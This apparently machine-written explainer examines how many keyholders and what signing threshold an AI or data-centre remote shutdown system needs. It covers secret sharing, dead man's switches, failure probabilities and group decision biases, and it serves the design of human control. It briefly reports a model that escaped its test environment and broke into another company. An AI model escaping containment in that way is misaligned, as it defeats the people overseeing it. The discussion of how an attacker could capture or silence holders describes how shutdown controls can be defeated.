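# How many people should hold the keys to a remote shutdown system?

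## What a shutdown key is and how key-holding can fail

A remote shutdown system lets people stop a machine, a network or an AI service from a distance by sending it an order. Anyone can send a message over a network, so the equipment must be able to tell a real order from a forged one. The usual solution is a key, a secret credential that lets its holder, a person or an organisation, take part in ordering, permitting or blocking a shutdown. The system's designers must decide how many holders to appoint and how many of them must act together for an order to count.

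Someone inside a data centre might be able to stop it in a minute. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, says in *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* that a shutdown at that scale "could be trivially easy", a matter of pulling a plug or cutting the power. But suppose an operator has to stop a data centre tonight, and it is in another country where the operator has nobody. The power controller accepts a stop order only if three of five named holders have signed it. One holder is on a long flight. Another changed phones last month and wiped the old one with her key still on it. A third refuses to sign because an hour ago a caller posing as the head of security warned him that a fake stop order was on its way. Only two holders sign, so the data centre keeps running.

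That is a failed shutdown, in which the system keeps running although the legitimate holders want it stopped. The caller could just as easily have talked three holders into signing by falsely claiming that intruders had taken over a data centre. That would be a wrongful shutdown, in which an attacker, a mistake or a holder acting without authority stops the system. The harm could go well beyond a few hours of downtime. Nicolas Papernot, a computer-security specialist at the University of Toronto, says in NDTV's *Can We Shut Down AI?* that as institutions build AI into their daily work, cutting off its computing power will also halt their legitimate functions, at a cost he calls "enormous".

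The question became pressing in 2026. In July OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a machine-learning company. Two days later, two members of Congress introduced a bill to make developers of the most powerful systems keep the ability to halt them, according to IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*. By November the Governor of California was proposing, in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), that the state have authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Klaassen and Frazier (2026) had by then objected, in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, that nobody had made clear who would trigger a shutdown.

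### Signatures, shares and thresholds

A digital signature relies on a pair of matching numbers, a private key and a public key. The holder keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute a signature from the exact text of a message. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the message, and the check fails if even one character has changed. The public key cannot be used to produce a signature. The data centre's power controller would therefore store five public keys and no secrets, so a thief who took it apart would learn nothing that helped to forge an order. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) relies on the same property in a design for AI chips that an adversary might obtain.

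The signature on an old order stays valid, so an eavesdropper who recorded last year's stop order could send it again. Petrie's solution is a nonce, a new random number that the machine generates for each request and that the signed reply must match.

The check shows only that somebody used the private key on this message. It does not show whether that person was the rightful holder, or whether the holder had been lied to.

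The rule that any three of the five holders must act together is called a threshold, written 3 of 5, or k of n in general. The simplest way to enforce it is a multisignature, in which each holder has a separate private key and the controller counts valid signatures until it has enough. The alternative is to create a single private key and split it into shares, so that any three holders can rebuild it but none has all of it. Each share then serves as its holder's key. Simply cutting the private key into five pieces would not work, because rebuilding it would take all five, and each piece would reveal part of it.

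Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, solved this with school algebra. Take the simplest case, in which any two holders must cooperate, and let the secret be 5. Draw a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at height 5 and rises by 3 at each step, and give each holder one point on it: 8 at step one, 11 at step two, 14 at step three. Any two holders can lay a ruler through their points and read off the 5. One holder alone is stuck, since a line through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. For a threshold of three the line becomes a parabola, which takes three points to fix, and higher thresholds need more complicated curves. (The real scheme works with remainders after division by a prime number, which leaves every possible secret exactly as likely as any other to someone with too few shares.)

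Shares can replace a large number of physical locks and keys. Shamir starts from a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only when six or more of them are present. With padlocks, each group of five scientists requires a different lock that none of the five can open. There are 462 such groups, so the cabinet needs 462 locks, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys. With shares, each scientist carries one number no longer than the secret.

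Splitting a key addresses a problem that the operator of the data centre faces. Shamir observes that a key is hardest to steal when it is kept in a single guarded place, but one breakdown, death or act of sabotage can then put it out of reach. Keeping copies in several places solves that problem but creates more opportunities for betrayal and human error. A 3-of-5 split survives the destruction of two shares, and even then an opponent who obtains two of the remaining three cannot rebuild the key.

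The shares do have to be combined to use the key, though. In Shamir's example of a company that signs its cheques digitally, three executives insert their cards into a device that rebuilds the signing key, uses it and destroys the copy. The whole key briefly exists in the device, so someone who had tampered with it could keep the key. A multisignature scheme never combines the holders' keys, and it records which holders signed.

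### Two kinds of switch

The data centre in the example has a stop-on-command switch, which leaves the system running until enough holders order it to stop. A dead man's switch stops the system unless enough holders keep renewing permission to run. The forum post *Dead-switches as AI safety tools* describes a simple version in which a mechanical timer cuts power to a cluster of AI processors unless a human operator resets it. A more elaborate version uses signed permits that expire. Petrie prefers this kind for chips because withholding a permit requires no connection to the chip, while an off signal can't reliably reach hardware that is in an unknown place, shielded and disconnected from the internet.

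The same accident to the same keys has opposite results in the two designs.

| What happens | Stop-on-command switch | Dead man's switch |
|---|---|---|
| Too many holders lose their keys | Nobody can stop the system (failed shutdown) | Permission lapses and the system stops (wrongful shutdown) |
| An attacker captures enough keys to meet the threshold | The attacker can stop the system at will (wrongful shutdown) | The attacker can renew permission indefinitely (failed shutdown) |
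| The link to the system goes down | Stop orders do not arrive (failed shutdown) | Renewals do not arrive (wrongful shutdown) |

Petrie lists ways that key-holding can fail for AI chips. An attacker who destroyed every authorising key would disable the chips permanently, and one who stole the keys could issue unlimited permits and bypass the off-switch. Petrie suggests permits that last for days, to leave time to restore contact by other means if the link breaks. But longer permits also delay a shutdown. If an operator has a problem tonight and the current permit has four days left, a dead man's switch is little help. Permits that lasted an hour would allow a faster shutdown, but the first long network fault would close the data centre.

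The effect of a threshold also depends on the type of switch. Under a 2-of-5 rule on a stop-on-command switch, any two holders can stop the data centre. With the same rule on a dead man's switch, any two can keep it running, so it stops only if at least four withhold permission. A low threshold therefore makes stopping easy with the first switch and hard with the second.

Some arrangements work only partly like a dead man's switch. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that at OpenAI, an AI monitor alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous, and responders must then pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. Pausing is the default, but on that description a person still has to do it, so the agent keeps running if no one responds to the alert. OpenAI's stated goal of "fully autonomous shutdown procedures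 for severe issues" would remove that dependence, but would presumably also cause more wrongful shutdowns.

Keys of either kind control only the equipment connected to the switch. Papernot points out in the NDTV article that if someone used AI to spread a computer worm, defenders would have to interrupt every copy at the same time, device by device. Shutting down one data centre would not stop the copies running elsewhere, however its keys were distributed.

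### Loss, leak and capture

A key is lost when its rightful holder can no longer use it and nobody else has it, for example because a phone is wiped, a passphrase is forgotten or the holder dies. Shutdown keys may go unused for years, so the number that still work can fall towards the threshold before anyone notices. Once a 3-of-5 system has only three working keys, any one of the remaining holders can block an order. A dead man's switch makes losses easier to catch, because holders who renew permission every week find out within a week that a key has stopped working, unless the same three people do all the signing.

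In a leak, someone else gets a copy of the key while the rightful holder still has it. The holder notices nothing wrong because the key still works. Leaks also accumulate, so an opponent who obtains one share this year and another in three years has two. With Shamir's scheme, the operator can respond by drawing a new curve through the same secret and issuing new shares, which do not combine with the old ones. With a multisignature, the operator removes the leaked key from the controller's list and adds a new one, but then has to worry about who is allowed to change the list. Staff turnover causes a milder form of the same problem. Shamir notes that a departing executive's share is gone only when the executive has made it inaccessible even to himself.

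Capture means that an attacker gains the use of a key by stealing it or by coercing, bribing or deceiving its holder. If a thief takes the only copy of a key, the attacker is one key closer to the threshold and the holders have one fewer to reach it with. An attacker can also capture a key without taking or copying it. The caller who posed as head of security did this through social engineering, which means deceiving or pressuring people into misusing or handing over access. New shares and stronger cryptography do not prevent this, because a deceived holder's signature is genuine.

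The calculation that makes 3 of 5 look safe also assumes that each key fails independently. A common cause is one event or flaw that leaves several keys disabled or captured at once, such as a defect in the device model that all five holders use to store their keys. If all five keys share a weakness, they may protect the data centre little better than one key would.

### Who holds a key and who may decide

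Holding a key gives someone the power to take part in a shutdown, but not necessarily the right to decide on one. Three holders who have fallen out with the operator can sign a stop order that passes all the controller's checks, and the shutdown is still wrongful. Conversely, the operator's chief executive may have the right to order a stop but hold no key.

In 2026, the US government used an export-control order to direct Anthropic to suspend access to its Claude Mythos and Fable models for all foreign nationals. The government had the authority to order the suspension, but Anthropic had the controls. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* reports that Anthropic could not separate American users from others, so it disabled the models for everyone, including the Americans the order did not cover.

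Authority may well be the scarcer of the two. Oren Perez's paper *The Law of Stop*, which Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained* summarises, analysed 1,213 AI incidents and found no usable stop in roughly 80% of them. In four out of five of those cases, the missing element was legal rather than technical. These proportions depend on how Perez classified the incidents, and the collection probably misses cases where someone stopped a system before it did harm. But if the figures are roughly right, a better distribution of keys would have changed little in most of these cases. California's proposed power has the opposite weakness. It would apply when companies refuse to contain a system that has gone wrong, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. A state official without a key would then depend on the people who had refused.

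The number of holders and the threshold are also separate choices. Going from 3 of 5 to 3 of 9 gives the operator more people to call and an attacker more people to trick, though both still need three. Going from 3 of 5 to 5 of 5 adds no holders, but it makes a forged order much harder to obtain and lets a single wiped phone block a genuine order. A holder can also have more than one key. Shamir describes a company that gives its president three shares, each vice-president two and every other executive one, with a threshold of three shares. Any three executives can sign a cheque, or two if one of them is a vice-president, or the president alone. Even if such a company had a dozen holders, an attacker would need to deceive only the president.

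## The mathematics of choosing a threshold

The 3-of-5 rule at the data centre looks like a sensible compromise, but so would 2 of 5 or 4 of 7. The mathematics for comparing such rules goes back to 1979, when Shamir's paper appeared and the mathematician G. R. Blakley published a threshold scheme of his own, which Shamir describes as somewhat less efficient. (The cryptographer David Chaum, in *How to Keep a Secret Alive*, points out that a technical report of his had put a similar technique into print before either of them.)

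Shamir singles out n = 2k − 1, where the threshold is a bare majority, such as 2 of 3, 3 of 5 or 5 of 9. The key can still be recovered after k − 1 shares are destroyed, and it stays secret even if k − 1 of the remaining k shares leak. In the 3-of-5 split, that meant two destroyed shares and two leaks.

This guarantee covers leaks but not thefts, since a theft also takes the key away from its holder. Suppose two of the data centre's five keys are lost and a thief takes a third. The thief has one key and the holders have two, so nobody can order a stop. In general, a k-of-n stop-on-command switch works as intended as long as two conditions hold:

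- lost keys + stolen keys ≤ n − k
- leaked keys + stolen keys ≤ k − 1

A 3-of-5 rule tolerates two lost keys and two leaked keys. Adding a sixth holder can raise only one of these limits. A 3-of-6 rule tolerates three losses but still only two leaks, while a 4-of-6 rule tolerates three leaks but only two losses. Raising both limits to three requires a seventh holder and a 4-of-7 rule.

### The binomial calculation

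The operator also needs to know how likely these accidents are. Suppose that each holder has a 90% chance of being able and willing to sign when the operator needs a stop, and that an attacker has a 2% chance per year of gaining use of each key. Suppose also that what happens to one holder doesn't affect the others. The two percentages are invented, but they are enough to compare the rules.

Write r for the chance that a holder can sign. The chance that exactly i of the n holders can sign is then

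C(n, i) × rⁱ × (1 − r)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i holders from n. The shutdown fails when fewer than k holders can sign, so its probability is the sum of these terms from i = 0 to i = k − 1. For 3 of 5, the chances that nobody, one holder or two holders can sign are 0.001%, 0.045% and 0.81%, which add up to 0.86%. An attacker can cause a wrongful shutdown with k or more keys, so that probability is the sum from i = k to i = n, with 2% in place of r.

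| Rule | Failed shutdown, each time the operator needs a stop | Wrongful shutdown by an attacker, per year | Keys an attacker must capture to force a stop | Holders an attacker must silence to prevent one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 10% | 2% | 1 | 1 |
| 1 of 5 | 0.001% | 9.6% | 1 | 5 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.046% | 0.38% | 2 | 4 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 0.008% | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.00008% | 4 | 2 |
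| 5 of 5 | 41% | 0.0000003% | 5 | 1 |
| 5 of 9 | 0.089% | 0.00004% | 5 | 5 |

If any one of five keyholders can stop the data centre, the operator can almost always find someone to do it, but an attacker also needs only one of the five. If all five must agree, a forged order is practically impossible, but two in five genuine orders fail. Under a 5-of-9 rule, genuine orders fail about a tenth as often as under a 3-of-5 rule, and attackers succeed about two hundred times less often.

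The choice between 2 of 5 and 3 of 5 is harder. The sum of the two percentages, 0.43% for 2 of 5 and 0.86% for 3 of 5, is misleading because the risk of a wrongful shutdown is there all year, while a failed shutdown can happen only when the operator needs a stop. If the operator needs one ten times a century, moving from 2 of 5 to 3 of 5 would prevent about 0.38 wrongful shutdowns per century and add about 0.08 failed ones. The higher threshold is then better unless a failed shutdown does more than about 4.6 times as much harm as a wrongful one. An operator who worries mainly about lost revenue would probably choose 3 of 5. One who thinks a failed shutdown could be catastrophic should choose 2 of 5, even though it is easier to abuse.

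These results are sensitive to the assumption that each holder can sign 90% of the time. If that fell to 70%, which seems possible at three in the morning, a 3-of-5 shutdown would fail 16% of the time and a 5-of-9 shutdown about 10% of the time.

### Deliberate attackers and the dead man's switch

A deliberate attacker chooses his targets, so it also matters how many holders he has to reach. He needs k keys to force a shutdown. To prevent one, he has to leave fewer than k holders able to sign, which means silencing n − k + 1 of them. These two numbers always add up to n + 1, so only adding holders can make both attacks harder. With five holders, raising the threshold from three to four means he needs one more key to force a shutdown but has to silence one fewer holder to block it.

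Shamir describes the same trade-off as one between majorities and minorities. A suitable threshold lets a large enough majority act and a large enough minority block action. He warns that giving every member a veto can paralyse the group.

A 3-of-5 system may well be easier to block than to abuse, even though an attacker must silence three holders to block it and capture three keys to abuse it. Capturing a key requires stealing something or winning somebody's cooperation, while silencing a holder only requires keeping that person from signing until the emergency is over. The false warning in the data centre example was enough to do that.

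With a dead man's switch the counts are reversed, so it takes k holders to keep the system running and n − k + 1 refusals to stop it. This is why a 2-of-5 rule needed four refusals. Stopping takes the same number of holders with either switch only under a bare-majority rule such as 3 of 5. An absent holder counts as a refusal, which helps when the operator wants the system to stop and hurts otherwise.

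A dead man's switch also risks a wrongful shutdown at every renewal, because too few holders may be available to sign. Under a 3-of-5 rule with weekly renewals, a 0.86% chance of missing the threshold each week becomes about a 36% chance of at least one wrongful shutdown in a year. With 2 of 5, it is about 2.4%. Holders given several days to sign would be more likely to do so than the 90% assumed here, but the risk would still build up over 52 renewals. That is a reason to set a lower threshold for renewing permission than for ordering a stop, although this also makes it easier for an attacker to keep the system running.

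### When one event takes every key

The very small numbers in the table depend on the keys failing independently. Add a 1% chance per year of a common cause that captures every key at once, such as a flaw in the one device model that all the holders use. The probability of a wrongful shutdown becomes

0.01 + 0.99 × (the probability from the table)

For 3 of 5 keys, that probability is 1.008%, about 130 times the figure in the table. For 5 of 9, it is 1.00004%. Requiring 50 of 99 keys would still leave it at 1%, because an event that captures every key meets any threshold.

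Giving holders different equipment helps. *Custody Protocols Using Bitcoin Vaults* (Swambo, Hommel and colleagues, 2020) proposes storing bitcoin with varied hardware and software, so that one bug or piece of malware does not defeat all the devices meant to back each other up. The threshold determines how much variety a shutdown system needs, because no single flaw should be able to capture k keys or disable n − k + 1 of them. For 3 of 5, this means that at most two holders may use the same model, so the operator needs three models, split two, two and one.

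If each device model has an independent 1% chance of a flaw, the probability of a wrongful shutdown falls from 1% to about 0.15%. About three-quarters of the remaining risk comes from a flaw that exposes two keys in the same year that an attacker gets a third by other means. The calculation assumes that the models are different inside. It also leaves out causes unrelated to devices, such as a caller who could deceive all five holders even if they had different phones.

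### A formula for the best threshold

Ray and Saraswathi (2025), in *Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin*, look for the best threshold directly. Their decision-maker owns bitcoin worth V and protects it with a k-of-n multisignature. They write the threshold as a fraction, τ = k/n. The owner has enough signatures with probability p(τ) and an attacker has enough with probability q(τ), and both probabilities fall as τ rises. An owner without enough signatures loses everything. If the owner and the attacker both have enough, they race for the money and a coin flip decides. The expected loss is therefore

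½ V p(τ) q(τ) + V (1 − p(τ))

To get an answer they assume that p(τ) = 1 − (a/2)τ² and q(τ) = 1 − (b/2)τ². The number a sets how quickly a higher threshold locks out the owner, and b how quickly it locks out the attacker. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives the optimum:

τ* = √((b − a)/(ab))

The paper's appendix prints an extra factor of 2 under the root, but taking the derivative gives the version without it. The formula works only if b is larger than a, that is, if a higher threshold hurts the attacker more than the owner. For a = 1 and b = 2.5, the values used in one of the paper's graphs, the optimum is √0.6, or about 0.77, between 3 of 4 and 4 of 5 keyholders.

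No one should use that number to set up a real switch, because the values of a and b only illustrate the method. Under the assumed curves, the owner has a 70% chance of reaching the money at the optimum, the attacker has a 25% chance, and the owner expects to lose 39% of it.

More fundamentally, the formula doesn't determine how many holders to have. Ray and Saraswathi treat 2 of 3 and 4 of 6 as equivalent because both fractions are two-thirds. They leave the difference to future research, but it is large. With the same 90% and 2% as before, a 2-of-3 shutdown fails 2.8% of the time, and an attacker has a 0.12% chance of being able to force one. With 4 of 6, those figures fall to 1.6% and 0.0002%. Ray and Saraswathi also assume that the owner's access and the attacker's are independent, though they acknowledge that an attacker may know something about the owner's habits.

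Their most surprising result is that better protection calls for a higher threshold. They argue that keeping the keys in a safe makes theft less likely, which reduces the drawback of a high threshold. In the binomial calculation, better protection favors a lower threshold. If an attacker has a 10% chance of capturing each of five keys, the two failure probabilities add up to 1.7% for 3 of 5 and 8.2% for 2 of 5. If better protection cuts that chance to 2%, 2 of 5 becomes the better rule, with a total of 0.43% compared with 0.86% for 3 of 5. The results differ because their assumed curves treat a safe as changing how steeply the attacker's chances fall as the threshold rises. The binomial calculation treats it as changing the chance of capturing each key, which seems closer to what a safe does.

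The coin flip does not apply to shutdown systems either, because an attacker with three of the keys can shut the data centre down whether or not the rightful holders still have theirs.

The paper's analysis of how a threshold should change over time may be more useful. Ray and Saraswathi describe a company whose chief executive, finance chief and operations chief hold keys under a 2-of-3 rule. After a year the rule drops to 1 of 3, in case two of them have lost their keys, and after five years the chairman alone can move the money. Ray and Saraswathi find that when attackers gain access over time, the threshold should fall if the owner loses access faster than the attacker gains it, and rise if the attacker is faster. A falling threshold could keep a rarely used shutdown switch usable as holders lose their keys. It would also help an attacker who captured one key and waited for the threshold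 to fall.

### When an extra key makes things worse

*On Cryptocurrency Wallet Design* (Eyal, 2021) treats each key as safe, lost, leaked or stolen, with a known probability for each state. A wallet is a rule about which combinations of keys can spend the money, and it fails if the owner can't spend or if an attacker can. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2022) noted that the four states also apply to other kinds of keys and accounts. A remote shutdown system likewise fails if its legitimate keyholders can't trigger a shutdown or if an attacker can. Eyal gives the two kinds of failure equal weight, but a shutdown operator might not.

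His first result concerns two keys with the same fault probabilities. If the rule requires both, the wallet works when both keys are safe, or when one is safe and the other has leaked. The probability is

safe² + 2 × safe × leak

A single key works with probability "safe". Requiring both keys is therefore better only if safe + 2 × leak is more than 1. Since the four probabilities add up to 1, this means a leak must be more likely than loss and theft combined. By the same argument, letting either key suffice is better only if loss is more likely than leak and theft combined. If neither condition holds, the owner does best to use a single key.

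Suppose each key has a 1% chance of loss, 1% of a leak and 1% of theft. A system with one key fails 3% of the time. A system with two keys fails about 4% of the time, whether it requires both keys or accepts either. An operator who appoints a second holder after a scare may therefore make failure more likely.

With three key holders, there are 18 possible rules for combining the keys, and Eyal checked all of them. The usual 2-of-3 rule is best over a wide range when losses and leaks are about equally likely. The rule should require only one key when losses are much more common than leaks, and all three when leaks are much more common.

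With four keys and no theft, the best rule is usually 2 of 4 if losses are more common than leaks and 3 of 4 if leaks are more common. When there is some risk of theft and the other risks are small and similar, Eyal finds that one of the best rules is to accept either one particular key plus any other, or the remaining three keys together. This is the same as giving one holder two of five votes and requiring three, much like the vice-president with two shares in Shamir's company.

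The fourth holder helps the operator very little, however. With all three faults at 1%, the lopsided rule fails 0.21% of the time, exactly as often as 2 of 3 without the fourth holder. Eyal found the same pattern in larger groups. If theft is the only fault, the failure probability falls roughly exponentially as keys are added, but only when the new key makes the total odd, because each theft counts against both of the limits given earlier. A system with three or four keys can withstand one theft, and it needs five to withstand two.

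The type of fault also matters, even when the total risk stays the same. Eyal gave each of three keys a 10% chance of some fault and calculated the best rule for different mixtures of fault types.

| What can happen to each key | Best rule | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Loss only, 10% | 1 of 3 | 0.1% |
| Leak only, 10% | 3 of 3 | 0.1% |
| Loss 5%, leak 5% | 2 of 3 | 1.45% |
| Theft only, 10% | 2 of 3 | 2.8% |

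The failure probability in the last row is 28 times that in the first. Keys that fail predictably are valuable because the operator can choose a threshold to suit them. A low threshold works well for keys that are likely to go missing but almost impossible to copy.

Eyal also found that adding keys can reduce failures more than making each key less likely to be lost. If every key has a 1% chance of theft, seven keys that each have a 3% chance of loss fail about a tenth as often as three keys that each have a 1% chance of loss. For an institution, this would favour seven fairly careful holders over three very careful ones, provided that their mistakes are independent.

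### Weak keys

*Asynchronous Authentication* (Mouallem and Eyal, 2023) proves that no sensible rule is best for all probabilities of key failure. For any two different rules, each works under some combination of lost and captured keys where the other fails. Compare a rule that requires keys A and B with one that requires only A. Only the second works if the owner has lost B, and only the first works if A has leaked. So nobody can recommend 3 of 5, or any other threshold, without at least a rough idea of how the keys are likely to fail.

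The number of possible rules grows so fast with the number of keys that checking them all is infeasible for more than a few keys. Mouallem and Eyal therefore wrote an algorithm that focuses on the most likely combinations of faults and finds a rule within a chosen margin of the best one. They used it to test whether unreliable keys are worth having.

One paper tests a wallet that requires two good keys, each with a 1% chance of loss and a 1% chance of leaking. This wallet fails 2% of the time. The paper then adds weak keys with a 30% chance of loss and no chance of leaking, such as a hard password that the owner has memorised and not written down. The best rule accepts any one weak key or a majority of the good keys, which here means both. The paper reports that two weak keys cut the failure probability to 0.6% and calls this an order of magnitude, although it is only about a factor of three.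 Under the best rule, the failure probability is 0.6% with one weak key and 0.19% with two, so the claimed improvement is right and the printed figure is probably the one for one weak key.

Keys that are easy to steal but hard to lose need the opposite rule. Answers to security questions, such as the name of a first pet, are easy to remember but also easy for others to find out. Mouallem and Eyal gave them a 30% chance of leaking and no chance of loss. Online services used to accept such answers in place of a password, which made it easy for attackers to get in. A better rule is to require all the answers as well as half of the good keys, rounded up. With this rule, adding two such questions again reduces failures by about a factor of ten.

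For the data centre, the first result would mean appointing a holder who is often out of reach and letting that person stop the system alone. The result depends heavily on this weak key having no chance of leaking. If it had even a 2% chance, adding it to the two good keys would raise the total probability of failure from 2% to 2.6%. A person who can stop a data centre alone is also an obvious target, and a 2% chance that somebody deceives that person does not seem high. The second result is easier to use. An extra check that every order must pass, such as a phrase known to all the holders, can add security even if it sometimes leaks, as long as nobody forgets it in an emergency.

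### What the models leave out

Every calculation here depends on fault probabilities, which hardly anyone has measured. In a plain-language summary of Eyal's paper, techdecsec (2021) notes that there are no public statistics and that users have to make their own estimates. The evidence was still thin five years later, when *SoK* (Becerra Sanchez, Iannillo and State, 2026) surveyed 77 papers on recovering cryptographic keys and found only three user studies. An operator can measure how often holders are available by calling them at random times and recording how many can sign. The chance that an attacker captures a key is much harder to estimate, because an organisation may go years without a serious attempt and then face a very capable attacker.

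Eyal assumes that faults are independent and leaves correlated faults to future work. His examples are an owner who keeps two keys in the same place and two employees who defect together. When faults were correlated through the 1% common cause, going from five holders to nine still made failed shutdowns rarer but barely changed the risk of a wrongful shutdown.

The calculations also assume a fixed set of keys. In practice, operators replace lost keys, and anyone who can approve a replacement can in effect add a keyholder. Becerra Sanchez and colleagues found in their survey that measures to prevent rightful users from being locked out also open new routes for abuse. If one administrator can change the list of public keys in the data centre's power controller, an attacker needs to deceive only that administrator, and the 3-of-5 rule offers little protection.

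These calculations also mostly leave out time. The 0.86% probability covers whether three holders can sign, but not whether they can do it in five minutes or five hours. A delay can also provide some of the protection that extra keys would. In the design by Swambo and colleagues, money leaving a vault stays locked for a set period, during which the owner can send it to a more secure wallet if the withdrawal looks wrong. A data centre could hold a stop order for ten minutes so that other holders could cancel it. That would guard against forged orders without raising the threshold, but a genuine emergency would last ten minutes longer, and the operator would have to decide how many holders it takes to cancel.

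The binomial table uses the same 90% availability for each holder in a group of nine as in a group of five. If each of the nine is a little less attentive because there are eight others, the larger group's advantage can disappear. If each holder's availability fell from 90% to 80%, a 5-of-9 shutdown would fail 2% of the time, more than twice as often as a 3-of-5 shutdown at 90%.

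## How adding holders changes what people do

The binomial calculation also included only wrongful shutdowns caused by an attacker. Honest holders can stop a system by mistake too, and a larger group is more likely to include someone who does. People may also take less care when others share the job. Anyone who can stop a data centre alone can make demands of the company that runs it.

### One mistaken holder

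Suppose any one of the five holders can stop the data centre, and all five see the same odd network traffic. Four of them blame a faulty logging tool. The fifth thinks an AI model is copying itself out of the building, so he stops the data centre. The other four are right, but their judgement doesn't affect the outcome.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that a group whose members can each act alone will act too often, even if everyone wants what is best for all and nobody's judgement is biased. Something similar happens at auctions, where the winner may well have paid too much, since all the other bidders valued the item at less (Armstrong, 2016, *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*).

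In the model, V is the true value of acting, which here means stopping the data centre. V is positive if the stop would do more good than harm. Each holder estimates V with a random error and acts if the estimate is above zero. Write F(x) for the chance that an error is smaller than x. When V is negative, the chance that at least one of n holders wrongly stops the data centre is

1 − F(−V)ⁿ

Bostrom and colleagues draw the errors in the estimates from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of the estimates fall within 1 of the truth. If a stop is harmful, with a true value of V = −1, a single holder mistakenly triggers it 16% of the time. The chance that at least one holder does so is 50% with four holders and 58% with five.

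The same model gives results for higher thresholds, if the holders reach their judgements independently.

| Rule | A harmful stop (V = −1) goes ahead | A justified stop (V = +1) fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 58% | 0.01% |
| 2 of 5 | 18% | 0.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.3% | 18% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.01% | 58% |

When a shutdown needs all five holders to agree, the most reluctant holder decides whether it happens, rather than the most alarmed one, who decides when any holder can act alone. Bostrom and colleagues treat both cases as forms of the unilateralist's curse, and one of their examples of a single member blocking action is the veto in the United Nations Security Council.

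They also note that the problem is milder when people can undo the action. An operator can usually restart a data centre, while the damage from a failed shutdown may be permanent. A holder who takes this into account will assign a positive V to many precautionary stops, and the model then gives no reason to avoid them.

### Deferring to the group

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone should be less ready to do so, by enough that the group no longer acts too often. The simplest way to apply it is to share evidence before anyone acts, but that takes time, and well-informed people may still disagree.

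A holder can also correct for the curse alone, by asking what it would mean if nobody else wanted to act. In a worked example where the true values also follow a bell curve, centred on zero, each of two people should act only if their estimate exceeds 0.54, and each of four only if it exceeds 1. With four holders, this threshold cuts the chance of the harmful stop from 50% to about 9%, but raises the chance that nobody orders the justified stop from under 0.1% to about 6%. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed*, a forum post, argues that people wrongly treat the curse as a flaw in all collective action, since agents who know they can be wrong will already hold back. But Bostrom and colleagues doubt that real people can reason this way, which requires at least a rough idea of how many others could act.

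The remaining option is for holders to follow a rule regardless of their private beliefs. The group could let one member decide, follow existing laws or hold a vote. In the paper's five-person example, a majority vote does nearly as well as people who know the true value. A 3-of-5 threshold is in effect a majority vote enforced by the equipment, so it doesn't depend on the holders' restraint. It still leaves out people without keys, such as patients whose hospital keeps its records in the data centre. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge there may be moral reasons to give everyone affected a vote.

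Deference can also block a justified stop. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most others with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. They admit that history does not clearly favour conformity, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites this concession against them. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than their failures, and that a wider electorate might have backed Ellsberg. They also suggest that people in the past may have been too deferential for other reasons, and that the unilateralist's curse happened to offset this.

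That last reply matters for shutdown keys, because holders who work for the operator have reasons not to order a stop, including lost revenue and their own careers. Suppose these pressures lower every holder's estimate by 1. Each holder then supports the justified stop half the time, so a 3-of-5 order fails 50% of the time and a 1-of-5 order fails 3% of the time. A majority rule corrects for random mistakes, but not for a reluctance that all the holders share.

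### More guards, less security

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear facilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards could increase the risk they were meant to reduce.

Sagan's first reason is that an extra component can make all the others fail. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints his comparison with aircraft engines. A second engine can keep an aircraft flying when the first fails, but it can also catch fire and destroy the aircraft. Sagan assumes that 40% of engine failures disable every other engine. If each engine had a 10% chance of failing, far more than a real one, an aircraft would be lost 10% of the time with one engine, 8.2% with two and 11.5% with three. Two engines are still the best choice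 when each engine is much more reliable. According to Sagan, Boeing used this kind of analysis when it gave the 777 two engines.

Hiring more guards makes it more likely that one of them works for the attackers. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, cites a database in which guards committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear facilities. That figure is a share of thefts, so it doesn't measure how much an extra guard adds to the risk.

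The nuclear-security researcher Matthew Bunn replied in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004) that a larger force can also cope better with a traitor. In his example of a force facing three attackers, one traitor among five guards is a serious problem, but one among twenty should make little difference. A larger force also has enough people to ensure that nobody does a critical task alone.

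Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* simulates Sagan's argument with a model in which managers respond to poor security by hiring more guards. Their capacity to supervise guards stays fixed, so the number of infiltrators grows faster than the guard force. Security improves for a while and then falls, which leads the managers to hire still more guards. The result depends on that fixed capacity, so vetting and supervision should expand along with the group. For a shutdown system, that would mean appointing another holder only when someone has time to vet and train that person.

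#### Relying on the others

Sagan's second reason is "social shirking", in which people do less because they expect others to do the work. This happens with people and not with spare engines because people know about each other. Ghaffarzadegan adds a related effect from psychology, in which bystanders assume an ambiguous situation is harmless because nobody else looks worried. Five holders who receive the same alert could each wait for somebody else to treat it as an emergency.

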